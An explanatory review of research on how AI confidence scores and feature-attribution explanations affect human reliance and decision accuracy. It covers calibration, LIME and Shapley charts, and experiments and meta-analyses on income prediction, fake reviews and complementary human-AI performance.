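# AI confidence scores and explanations in human decision making: when they help, when they harm, and why distinct errors matter

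## How people decide with AI advice

In an AI-assisted decision, a person sees an AI system's recommendation and makes the final choice. Hospitals use such systems to flag patients who may soon need readmission, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and lenders to judge loan applications. The final choice stays with a person partly because legal, ethical or safety reasons often rule out full automation, and partly in the hope that the person and the AI will catch each other's mistakes. Designers often show a confidence score or a local explanation next to the recommendation, hoping it will help people tell good advice from bad. A confidence score is the AI's stated probability that its prediction for this case is correct. A local explanation accounts for that one prediction, usually by showing how much, and in which direction, each feature of the case influenced it.

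### One case from start to finish

Suppose a doctor sees a patient who is sneezing and has a headache but does not feel tired. The doctor thinks it is a cold. The software then predicts flu with 80% confidence. The doctor can keep the first answer or switch, and a laboratory test some days later shows which diagnosis was right. If the software had also predicted a cold, the doctor would have had little left to decide, so advice mainly affects decisions when the doctor and the software disagree.

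Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice. In 20 of them, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, which let researchers see what the advice changed. Clinical software may well show its prediction immediately, and then nobody knows what the doctor would have decided without it. The studies' participants were also seldom doctors. In 20 of the 22 studies, they were lay people or online crowd workers.

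### Where a confidence score comes from

A neural network that sorts cases into categories computes a raw score for each possible answer. A function called softmax then turns those scores into positive numbers that add up to one. For example, raw scores of 2.4 for flu and 1.0 for a cold become about 0.80 and 0.20. The network predicts the answer with the largest number, and that number is its confidence score.

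This conversion does not guarantee that a confidence of 0.80 means an 80% chance of being right. Suppose the software predicts flu at 80% for ten patients. If about eight of them have flu, its confidence is calibrated; if only six do, it is overconfident by 20 points. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition for calibration as P(prediction correct | confidence = p) = p, for every value of p. Ten cases are far too few to check this, so researchers sort many predictions into bins by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. When Guo and colleagues did this for image classifiers, a small network of an older design was well calibrated. A newer 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its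 accuracy.

Calibration also doesn't guarantee that confidence scores will show which answers are more likely to be wrong. For example, two programs might each diagnose the same ten patients and get seven right. One gives every diagnosis 70% confidence. The other gives 100% to four diagnoses, all correct, and 50% to the other six, three of them correct. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second program's scores help the doctor choose which patients to look at again.

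*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three signals of a language model's confidence: the probabilities it assigns to the words it produces, the confidence it states when a user asks ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly on another, and users normally see only the text. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises research finding that the later stages of training, which turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, tend to make the word probabilities less well calibrated. Developers rarely publish the figures that would show how large the problem is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration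 results.

### What a local explanation looks like

The explanation is usually a bar chart with one bar per feature. Suppose the software gives an average patient a 30% chance of flu. For the patient above, the bar for sneezing adds 35 points, the bar for headache adds 25, and the bar for "no fatigue" points the other way and subtracts 10. The total is the 80% shown on the doctor's screen.

Two methods produce most such charts. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, using these same three symptoms as an example. LIME makes many altered copies of the case with some features removed, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum that imitates the model's output for cases close to the original. The weights become the bars. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted Shapley values, an idea from game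 theory, to the same purpose. This method starts from the model's average prediction, adds the features one at a time, records how far each one moves the prediction, and averages those movements over every possible order of adding them. Starting from the average prediction, the Shapley bars add up exactly to the model's prediction for the case, which LIME's bars may not do.

The chart describes the model, not the illness. A long bar for sneezing means that sneezing strongly influenced the model's prediction, which may be a mistake. The doctor has to use medical knowledge to judge whether the prediction is probably right.

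### More trust and better-placed trust

Much of the vocabulary for how people use AI advice is older than modern AI. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. A doctor with little trust in the software may still rely on it at the end of a long shift. Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong. Lee and See's examples include the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Underreliance is rejecting the AI when it is right, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers that could have helped them. Underreliance gets less attention but may be more common. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review by Hemmer and colleagues that found it was.

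Researchers count these errors differently. If the doctor and the software start with the same wrong diagnosis and the doctor sticks to it, ten of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review would count this as overreliance. Ten others count only errors made after a disagreement, on the grounds that advice matching the person's own mistake did not cause it. Overreliance rates from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

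Trust calibration means relying on the AI more when it is likely to be right and less when it is likely to be wrong. It describes the person's behaviour, whereas calibrated confidence describes the AI's numbers. Raising trust is a different goal. Suppose a doctor and a software tool disagree on 100 patients, each of whom has either a cold or flu, so exactly one diagnosis is right each time. The software is right on 70. A doctor who switches to its diagnosis half the time, without being able to tell when it is right, gets 35 correct answers by switching and 15 by keeping the original diagnosis, or 50 in all. If a persuasive display raises switching to 80% but the doctor still can't tell when the software is right, the total becomes 56 plus 6, or 62. The doctor is more accurate but no better at spotting bad advice, and now follows it 24 times instead of 15. If the software were right on only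 30 of the 100 patients, the same increase in switching would reduce correct answers from 50 to 38.

Better-placed trust can improve decisions without the doctor trusting the software more often. In this case, the software is again right on 70 and the doctor still switches 50 times, but 45 of those switches happen when the software is right and only 5 when it is wrong. The doctor then gets 70 right, 45 by switching and 25 by keeping the original answer.

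An experiment cannot separate these two routes if it reports only that people accepted more advice or became more accurate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of cases people handled correctly by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they raised acceptance about equally for right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

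The most demanding standard is complementary performance, where the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, compare two tasks from one study that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI. On photographs of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Many papers would report the hotel result as a benefit because the team beat unaided people, but letting the AI decide alone would have been more accurate. Across 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations typically followed the hotel pattern, beating people alone by a wide margin but doing worse than the better of the person and the AI.

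### Learning where an AI fails

An AI's error region is the set of cases it gets wrong, and its error boundary is the edge of that set. A doctor who knew exactly which patients an AI gets wrong would not need a confidence score or an explanatory chart to decide when to rely on it. People also have error regions. When a person's error region overlaps little with the AI's, the two make distinct errors, and one is often right where the other is wrong.

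*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used a game to test how easily people learn an AI's error boundary from experience. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk judged whether objects on a simulated assembly line were defective. For each object, an AI called Marvin gave a recommendation. The worker could accept it or press a "compute" button that always produced the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting Marvin's recommendation paid 4 cents when it was right and cost 16 when it was wrong, so accepting made sense only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers set the rule for defects at random, so workers could not learn to spot defects themselves and could only learn when Marvin failed. Each version of the game had 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying.

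Workers did learn, but with setbacks. One worker's AI, Marvin, failed on small circles. The worker first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones before learning to override it on those too. After another mistake on a red one, the worker seems to have realised only around the 45th round that colour didn't matter.

Workers' performance depended heavily on the pattern of Marvin's errors. Workers earned more when Marvin failed on one simple combination, such as red squares, than when it failed on either of two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to rule out. They also did worse when the errors were more random. When Marvin failed on 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the pattern and on no others, workers still improved with practice, but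 more slowly the lower that percentage was. When it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that didn't, the share of workers making the better choice stayed close to half.

That last result probably overstates the difficulty a little. With a 15% failure rate outside the pattern, accepting Marvin there earned an average of 1 cent instead of 4, so even a worker who understood everything had little reason to act on it. More important for what follows, the compute button never failed, so the human side of this game had no error region of its own. The experiment therefore tests whether people can learn where an AI goes wrong, but not whether they would do any better there.

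Outside the laboratory, people also have expectations about what an AI can do. They tend to assume that what is hard for a human is hard for a machine, and Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that a mistake on an easy problem lowers people's estimate of an AI's accuracy more than a mistake on a hard one. People also expect an AI that is good at one task to be good at others, and *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that they still expect this after seeing evidence against it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of people predicting where a language model would succeed after seeing it succeed or fail elsewhere. They found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it, because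 it fails where people do not expect it to.

It is less clear how much such beliefs affect behaviour. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI that drew diagrams and made one, three or five mistakes in ten, then asked what they would pay to use it for a chance at a 50-cent prize. Bids fell from 27 cents to 24 to 21 as the number of mistakes rose. It made no significant difference whether the mistakes were on easy or hard diagrams. People seem to track roughly how often an AI fails more readily than they track which tasks it fails on.

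Teaching users directly when to rely on the AI can help. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to find groups of cases where people relied on the AI wrongly, described each group in plain language, and taught users the descriptions. Some of the human-AI teams became more accurate. A confidence score should in principle offer the same benefit with less effort, because it marks each doubtful case and the doctor doesn't have to learn which kinds of cases the AI gets wrong.

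Information about an AI's reliability often fails to improve the decisions people make with it. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither confidence scores nor explanations made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. That result is an average over very different tasks, so scores or explanations may still help with some of them. In the income-prediction experiments in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), confidence scores improved trust calibration but not accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who had already seen the AI's answer grew more confident after reading an explanation, while their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

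## The view that confidence and explanations improve decisions

The optimistic view starts from *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), in which the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who reasons correctly can never expect to do worse by looking at free information before deciding. A confidence score or an explanation takes only moments to read, and a doctor who finds it useless can ignore it and decide as before.

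### Why free information should not hurt

In the proof, u(a, x) is the value of taking action a when the truth is x. Without extra information, the best a person can do is choose the action with the highest expected value, which is worth max_a E[u(a, x)]. A person who first sees a signal s, such as a confidence score, can choose the best action for each value of s, which is worth E[max_a E[u(a, x) | s]] on average. For every value of s, that action's expected value is at least as high as that of the action the person would have chosen without the signal, so the average cannot be lower.

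Confidence scores help only if they change some decisions. In the earlier example, a doctor and a software tool disagree on 100 patients, and the software is right on 70. A doctor who knows only this should always switch to the software's diagnosis, and will get 70 right. Suppose the software gives high confidence scores to 60 patients and is right on 54 of them, and gives low scores to the other 40 and is right on 16. The doctor should then switch only when the score is high, which gives 54 correct diagnoses among the high-score patients and 24 among the low-score patients, for a total of 78. But if the software were right on 48 of the 60 and 22 of the 40, it would still beat the doctor on the low-score patients. The doctor should then switch every time, and would get 70 right with or without the scores.

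A confidence score can improve more decisions the better it separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2025) calls this property "metacognitive sensitivity" and shows that an AI with more of it can help people make better decisions.

Good's proof applies to an ideal reasoner, which real users are not. Reading a chart takes attention. A doctor may not know how often the software is right when it shows 80%. People who count the same evidence twice, once in their own judgement and again in the AI's, can do worse with more information. Many people also fail to use even simple information about an AI. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the researchers told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Copying every answer would have scored about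 76% if that record held, but participants who saw the AI's answers got only about half right.

### Explanations that reveal bad reasons

Ribeiro and colleagues made the more practical argument that explanations can reveal flaws that accuracy figures miss. Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on test data, but test data often share the quirks of the data the model learned from. For example, patient ID numbers in a hospital's records might happen to correlate with a diagnosis. A model that relied on them would do well in testing and fail on new patients. An explanation chart with "patient ID" as its longest bar would reveal the problem.

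Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to sort posts from a standard collection of online discussions into Christianity and atheism. It was right on 94% of the test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On websites about the same subjects, the model's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many of these misleading words, scored only 88.6% on the test posts but 69.0% on the websites. Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the worse model. When the researchers showed crowd workers explanations from both models side by side, most picked the better one. Other workers, with no training in machine learning, improved the worse model by marking irrelevant words for deletion,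 which took each worker a few minutes per round.

For their best-known test, the researchers deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the model predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers then showed ten predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The model had mislabelled a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing which parts of each photograph had influenced the prediction. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

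The students clearly learned what was wrong with the model. The drop in trust is harder to interpret because everyone saw a bad model, and the same display might also have lowered their trust in a good one. LIME also has a technical problem with photographs, because it removes a feature by covering a patch of the picture, often with the patch's average colour. *LIMEtree* (2020) points out that snow covered in off-white still looks like snow, so the explanation can depend on the covering colour. Ribeiro and colleagues knew what to look for because they had planted the flaw, but someone checking an unfamiliar model would not.

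These experiments also asked people to judge a whole model. That judgment is useful to a developer, who can retrain a model that relies on snow. But a doctor has to decide whether a prediction about one patient is right, and a model can be right for a bad reason. A model that relies on snow would still correctly identify most of the wolves in the photographs, because most of them had snow behind them.

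### Early experiments on people's decisions

Some of the best early evidence for confidence displays comes from pilots. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested a computer aid that helped pilots deal with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence as it changed had fewer icing-related stalls than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, which suggests that they weren't simply following the aid more often. However, pilots can check the advice by seeing how the aircraft responds, which someone assessing a loan application can't do.

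Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, found a large gain on a very different task, in which crowd workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each version of the experiment had 80 workers, who each judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for every correct answer. Unaided workers got about 51% right, barely better than guessing, while the AI got 87%. Highlighting the words that most influenced the AI's answer, without showing the answer, helped only slightly. Showing the answer raised accuracy to about 62%. Adding a statement that the AI was about 87% accurate raised it to about 75%, and adding an explanation instead had a similar effect.

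Workers could have made this 24-point gain without judging the advice. Suppose someone copies the AI on a random fraction f of the reviews and relies on their own judgement for the rest. Their expected accuracy is 0.87f + 0.51(1 − f), so copying two-thirds of the time gives 75%. Copying every time would have given 87%. As with the doctor and the persuasive display, following a much better AI more often is enough to raise accuracy.

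Lai and Tan found some evidence that workers simply deferred to the AI. In a further test that varied the AI's displayed accuracy, workers trusted the AI more when they saw a figure than when they didn't, even if it was low. But workers also followed the AI's correct answers more often than its incorrect ones, so they may have had some ability to distinguish them.

An experiment can measure what explanations add only if one group sees the AI's predictions without them. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) included such a group among its 300 crowd workers. Each worker predicted either whether a person had a high income or whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the AI's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanation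 was a short rule listing the features that were enough to determine the prediction, regardless of the others. Everyone made 50 decisions and learned after each one whether they had been right.

On the income task, the AI was right about 84% of the time. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) lists average accuracies of 64% for people working alone, 70% for those given predictions, and 73% for those given predictions and explanations. The gain from predictions was statistically significant, but the further gain from explanations was not. On the reoffending task, the AI was right only about 69% of the time and people alone about 64%, and neither predictions nor added explanations made a significant difference. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the prediction-only group, they might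 have credited explanations with the whole improvement on the income task.

They also found that participants agreed with the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, with or without explanations. This is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, because there were only two possible answers. Someone who is right 64% of the time and never looks at the AI will match 64% of its correct answers and 36% of its wrong ones, if the two make mistakes independently. Only 14 of the 200 participants who saw the AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI on the same cases. Ten of those 14 were in the reoffending group without explanations, and three were in the one with explanations.

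### Pooled results

With 50 people per group, Alufaisan and colleagues could expect to detect a medium-sized effect but not a small one. Combining many experiments makes small effects easier to detect. The most direct analysis of this kind, Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, people sorted cases into categories. Haag compared people who saw an AI's prediction and an explanation with people who saw only the AI's output.

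Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by an average of 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). In Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of accuracy across participants was about 11 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 would mean about one more correct answer per 100 decisions. A single experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

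Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear assignment to groups or the exclusion of participants after the experiment had begun. The average effect was 0.05 in the low-risk studies, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.28 in the high-risk studies. The type of explanation made no detectable difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature-based explanations, 0.07 for those that showed similar cases, and −0.02 for those that showed how the case would have to differ for the prediction to change.

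AI assistance as a whole had a much larger effect. People who saw predictions and explanations outperformed people with no AI help by 0.52 standard deviations, so most of the benefit seems to come from the predictions. Haag's analysis provides less evidence about confidence scores, because some of the comparison groups already saw them.

Schemmer and colleagues had reached a similar result with less data. They found an average effect of 0.07 (interval −0.15 to 0.30) across 11 comparisons of explanations with predictions alone, with 999 participants. They counted confidence scores as a kind of explanation, and two of the comparisons tested scores alone. The effect was −0.03 in the first, which had only nine people in each group, and 0.02 in the second, which tested recognising dog breeds and had about 150 in each group.

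The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues used a harder standard, comparing people and AI together with whichever was better alone. Its 370 effect sizes averaged −0.23, so the combination did worse on average. The average was −0.25 in experiments with explanations and −0.21 in those without. It was −0.12 in experiments with confidence scores and −0.29 in those without, a wider gap that favored showing scores. Both gaps could be due to chance. These comparisons are also less reliable than Haag's because they are between different experiments, and the experiments that showed confidence scores may also have used different tasks or better AIs.

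Whether the person or the AI was stronger mattered far more. Where the AI was better alone, adding it improved people's performance by 0.74, but the combination still fell 0.54 short of the AI. Where the person was better, the combination beat both by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Part of the difference may also come from comparing the combination with whichever of the two did better alone. A stronger person can meet that standard by ignoring the AI's advice and needs only a few good suggestions to exceed it, while a weaker person has to give up most of their own judgements to reach it.

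Most of those experiments predate widespread use of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative systems, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. The agents collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, close to the earlier figure of 0.64. Only 171 of the effect sizes had a matching measure of the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35.

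This time, experiments with explanations showed significantly larger gains over people alone. This is the most favourable pooled result for the optimistic view, but it has the same weakness as the hotel-review experiment. Gains were also larger when the AI was better at the task than the people were, so explanations could produce this pattern simply by making people follow a strong AI more often. The researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the result as a hypothesis for future experiments.

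### What an average near zero can hide

An average effect near zero could mean that explanations do almost nothing, or that they help in some settings and harm in others. Schemmer and colleagues estimated from the variation among their studies that the true effect in a new study could plausibly range from −0.59 to 0.74 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is about 10 percentage points, that is from about six points worse to seven points better.

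Schemmer and colleagues' sample includes experiments in which explanations appeared to help and others in which they appeared to harm. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2020), people judged from photographs whether meals were high in fat. Those who saw only the AI's predictions got 68% right, and those who also saw explanations got 74%. On Alufaisan and colleagues' reoffending task, people got 63.9% right without explanations and 60.0% with them. Schemmer and colleagues count this as the largest harm in their sample, with an interval that excludes zero. But Alufaisan and colleagues' own tests found no difference close to significant between those groups, so this result is weak evidence that explanations do harm.

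Haag's larger sample suggests that such swings are less common. Chance could not account for about half of the variation among its 68 comparisons. After Haag removed the five most unusual results, that share fell to 15% and the average effect barely changed. Most of the experiments are therefore consistent with roughly the same small benefit.

Opposite effects can also cancel out within a single experiment. If an AI is right in half of its disagreements with people, an explanation that increases their acceptance of good and bad advice by the same amount leaves their accuracy unchanged. In 2021, Bansal, Wu and colleagues reported that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was right. By contrast, people in the dog-breed experiment who saw the AI's confidence scores followed its advice less often, but their accuracy was almost identical, at 80.1% with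 scores and 79.9% without.

Explanations can also change which mistakes people make. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) asked people to identify toxic online comments, and highlighted the passages that an AI had classified as toxic. Accuracy stayed at about 52%, but people tended to miss more toxic comments and flag fewer harmless ones. According to Schemmer and colleagues, the researchers suggested that people paid less attention to the text that wasn't highlighted. The highlights would hurt a website that cares more about missed abuse than about false alarms.

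The averages also depend on which tasks researchers chose. In about two-thirds of the effect sizes in the 2024 meta-analysis, the AI outperformed the person. In those experiments, people could improve on the AI only by overriding it on cases that it got wrong and they got right. The pooled figures do not show how many such cases there were. If there were few, even a score that perfectly identified the AI's mistakes could have helped people improve on the AI only slightly.

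## The experiments behind the error-overlap proposal

In their 2020 experiments, Zhang and colleagues expected a confidence score to show people when to trust the AI, and so make their decisions more accurate. The score did help people judge when to trust the AI, but their decisions did not become more accurate. To try to explain why, the researchers proposed that confidence scores and explanations help only where people and the AI err on different cases.

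### Predicting incomes

In the first experiment, 72 crowd workers on Mechanical Turk read short profiles of real people and predicted whether each one earned more than $50,000 a year. The profiles came from about 48,800 records from the 1994 US census. Each profile listed the person's age, employer, education, marital status, occupation, ethnic background, sex and weekly working hours. On each trial, participants made their own prediction, received whatever help their group got from the AI, and then made a final choice. Their pay depended partly on how many final choices were right.

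The experiment varied three things at once, which made eight groups of nine people. Half of the participants saw the AI's confidence score. Half saw the AI's prediction, while the others had to decide whether to hand the case to the AI without knowing its answer. Half worked with an AI that used all eight facts, while the others worked with one that lacked marital status, which the participants could still see. Comparing everyone who saw scores with everyone who didn't therefore puts 36 people on each side, but each combination of the three conditions has only nine.

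Zhang and colleagues drew the 40 trials in equal numbers from five bands of AI confidence, from 50–60% up to 90–100%, rather than at random. If confidence is calibrated, the AI should be right on about 55% of trials in the lowest band, 95% in the highest and 75% overall, and its actual accuracy on the 40 trials was 75%. It was right about 84% of the time on ordinary records from the same census, so the experiment contained many more doubtful cases than ordinary use would. The extra doubtful cases gave the confidence scores more chances to be useful and brought the AI's accuracy closer to that of the participants, who got 65% right on their own.

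The researchers measured trust by what people did. The switch percentage is how often a participant adopted the AI's answer after initially disagreeing with it. The agreement percentage is how often the participant's final answer matched the AI's, whatever the reason. Suppose a participant initially disagrees with the AI on 12 of the 40 trials and switches on 6 of them. The switch percentage is 50% and the agreement percentage is 85%. The agreement percentage would have been 70% even if the participant had ignored the AI, so the switch percentage is a better measure of the AI's influence.

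Papantonis and Belle (2023) object in *Why not both?* that both numbers measure reliance rather than trust. The objection is fair, but it matters less for accuracy, which depends on what people do with the advice.

### Better-placed trust and unchanged accuracy

Participants who saw confidence scores used them, switching to the AI more often when its confidence was high. They differed from participants without scores mainly when the AI's confidence was above 80%. Zhang and colleagues report this interaction between seeing the scores and the AI's level of confidence as F(4, 256) = 15.8. The F value compares the size of a pattern in the data with the size random variation would produce. It would be around 1 if the scores had changed switching by the same amount in every confidence band, and a value near 16 almost never happens by chance in an experiment of this size.

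Papantonis and Belle found something similar in a modified version of the task with 112 people. They asked participants how much they had relied on the AI for each answer. Those who saw its prediction and its confidence score reported relying on it 9.8% more when it was confident. Two other groups saw the same score along with more information, such as how often the AI was right when it gave each answer. Their reported reliance hardly varied with the AI's confidence. The extra information may have distracted them from the score, or given them reasons to doubt it.

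In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, final accuracy was about the same with confidence scores as without them. Summaries of research on AI advice sometimes give the false impression that the scores made people less accurate.

A confidence score of 55% means the AI's answer is little better than a coin toss. The researchers' explanation is that knowing this helps only if the person has a better answer, and in this task people usually didn't, because the profiles that were hard for the AI were hard for them too. Imagine a married man of 45 who left school at 18 and works 50 hours a week in sales. If about half of people like him earn more than $50,000, the AI's confidence will be low. A crowd worker who sees the same eight facts has nothing else to go on and will be unsure too. Suppose the worker and the AI disagree on ten such profiles, and each is right on five. The worker will get five right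 by always switching to the AI's answer or by never switching, and will average five by switching at random.

That explains why distrusting the AI's low-confidence answers didn't help, but the scores mainly changed how people responded to its high-confidence ones. Switching to an answer that is 90% likely to be right should usually help. However, people also get most of the easy profiles right, so they have few chances to switch. Suppose that on the 16 trials above 80% confidence, the AI is right 90% of the time, people are right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about five of the 16, and the AI will be right on about three-quarters of those. If seeing the scores makes people 20 percentage points more likely to switch when they disagree, each participant will switch about one more time and gain half a correct answer on average, or about one percentage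 point over the 40 trials.

The experiment was too small to detect a gain like that. The accuracy of someone who is right 70% of the time on average will vary by about 7 points between sets of 40 trials through luck alone. With 36 people in each group, the researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 5 points, but not one of 1 or 2. So the unchanged accuracy is good evidence that the scores had no large benefit on this task, but they may have had a small one.

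### Nine people with explanation charts

The second experiment tested whether explanations would affect trust the way confidence scores had. Nine participants saw the AI's prediction with a bar chart of Shapley values. Zhang and colleagues compared them with participants from the first experiment who had seen the prediction without a chart.

The charts did not improve trust calibration. Accuracy was slightly lower with them, but the difference was not statistically significant. The accuracy result should carry very little weight, because two groups of nine can easily differ by several points by chance, and an experiment this size can reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. The nine people who saw charts were also added to an existing experiment rather than randomly assigned.

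The charts did not make clear to people when the AI was unsure. In principle they contain that information, since the average prediction plus all the bars gives the prediction for the case, but the reader has to add up the bars or at least have a rough sense of how they balance out.

Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the chart for a low-confidence prediction can still look convincing. Suppose a chart starts at 24%, the approximate share of people in the census data who earned more than $50,000. Being married adds 30 points and a management job adds 22, while a short education subtracts 14 and being young subtracts 10. The total is 52%, so the AI predicts a high income with almost no confidence. But the two longest bars, marriage and management, fit what most people believe about who earns well, so a participant who checks whether the main reasons make sense will decide that they do. The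 two shorter bars, which nearly reverse the prediction, are easy to overlook.

A confident prediction can also come with short bars. The bars show how a person differs from the average, and the average person in the data already has a 76% chance of earning $50,000 or less. If someone's job and education lower the chance of a high income by 9 points in total, the AI will predict a low income with 85% confidence, but the chart may show only a few short bars. Anyone who takes long bars as a sign of confidence would trust the 52% prediction more than the 85% one.

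Training people to read the charts may not be enough. In Papantonis and Belle's experiment, participants in the explanation group had to pass a short test on how the charts worked before taking part, and they also saw the confidence score. They understood the model better than the other groups did, but on profiles where both they and the AI were confident, their accuracy fell slightly after they saw the AI's output. The fall was statistically significant only in this group. Papantonis and Belle suggest that the explanations and high scores together led people to rely on the AI a little too much.

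### Hiding marital status from the AI

Half of the participants in the first experiment should have had an advantage over the AI, because they knew whether each person was married, which was information the AI lacked. Marital status is one of the better predictors of income in this census. If the AI made mistakes because it lacked this information, people could have corrected them, and could have used low confidence scores to decide which predictions to try correcting.

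In practice, the AI was almost as accurate on the census records without marital status (83%) as with all eight facts (84%). One likely reason is that the other facts partly reveal marital status. A man of 50 is much more likely to be married than a man of 20, and working hours and occupation provide further hints. A model trained on thousands of records can learn to use those hints.

The AI also had less accuracy to lose than its 84% suggests. According to the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, which describes the same census records, 76% of the people in them earned $50,000 or less, so a program that always predicted a low income would be right 76% of the time. All eight facts together added only about 8 points to that, and removing one of them lowered the AI's accuracy by one point. If that point represents the mistakes people could have corrected, each participant would have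 seen an average of less than half of one such mistake in 40 trials, or perhaps slightly more because the trials included so many hard cases.

Although the two versions of the AI were similarly accurate, they could have made different mistakes, with each right on a similar number of profiles that the other got wrong. Only comparing their answers case by case would settle this. But to benefit from knowing that someone was married, a participant would still have had to judge better than the AI what that meant for someone of that age, sex and occupation.

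Yunfeng Zhang, one of the three researchers, later helped run a stronger version of this test. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict whether students would pass a class, and withheld three of the ten facts about each student from the AI. The AI was right on 60% of trials and people working alone on 61.9%, but this time their answers often differed, matching on only 62.3% of trials. Because there were only two possible answers, exactly one of the two sides was right on the other 38%, so someone who always knew which side to believe would have scored about 80%.

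The four groups that worked with the AI scored between 61% and 61.9%, no better than people alone. The problem was clearest on trials where the AI was wrong and had low confidence. People working alone got 61.8% of these right, while people who saw the AI's answer got between 36% and 44% right, so many of them must have given up a correct answer, or never reached it, because the AI had suggested the wrong one. Among those who saw the AI's answer, the group that did best on these trials had been told whether the AI's confidence was low or high, and had more time when it was low.

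The study's design made overreliance likely. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, which was true in the practice trials but far too high for the real ones, and showed them its answer before they had given their own. Even so, the result is evidence that distinct errors are not enough to improve decisions. People also have to keep weighing their own judgment when the AI disagrees with it.

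### An explanation after the fact

Zhang and colleagues concluded that better trust calibration is not sufficient to improve decisions, and that people may also need to know enough things the AI doesn't to make up for its mistakes. The first conclusion describes what happened in their experiment, while the second is a hypothesis. They had designed the experiment to test the effects of scores and charts, and noticed only afterwards that people and the AI tended to fail on the same profiles. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) describes this as a "post-experimental" observation.

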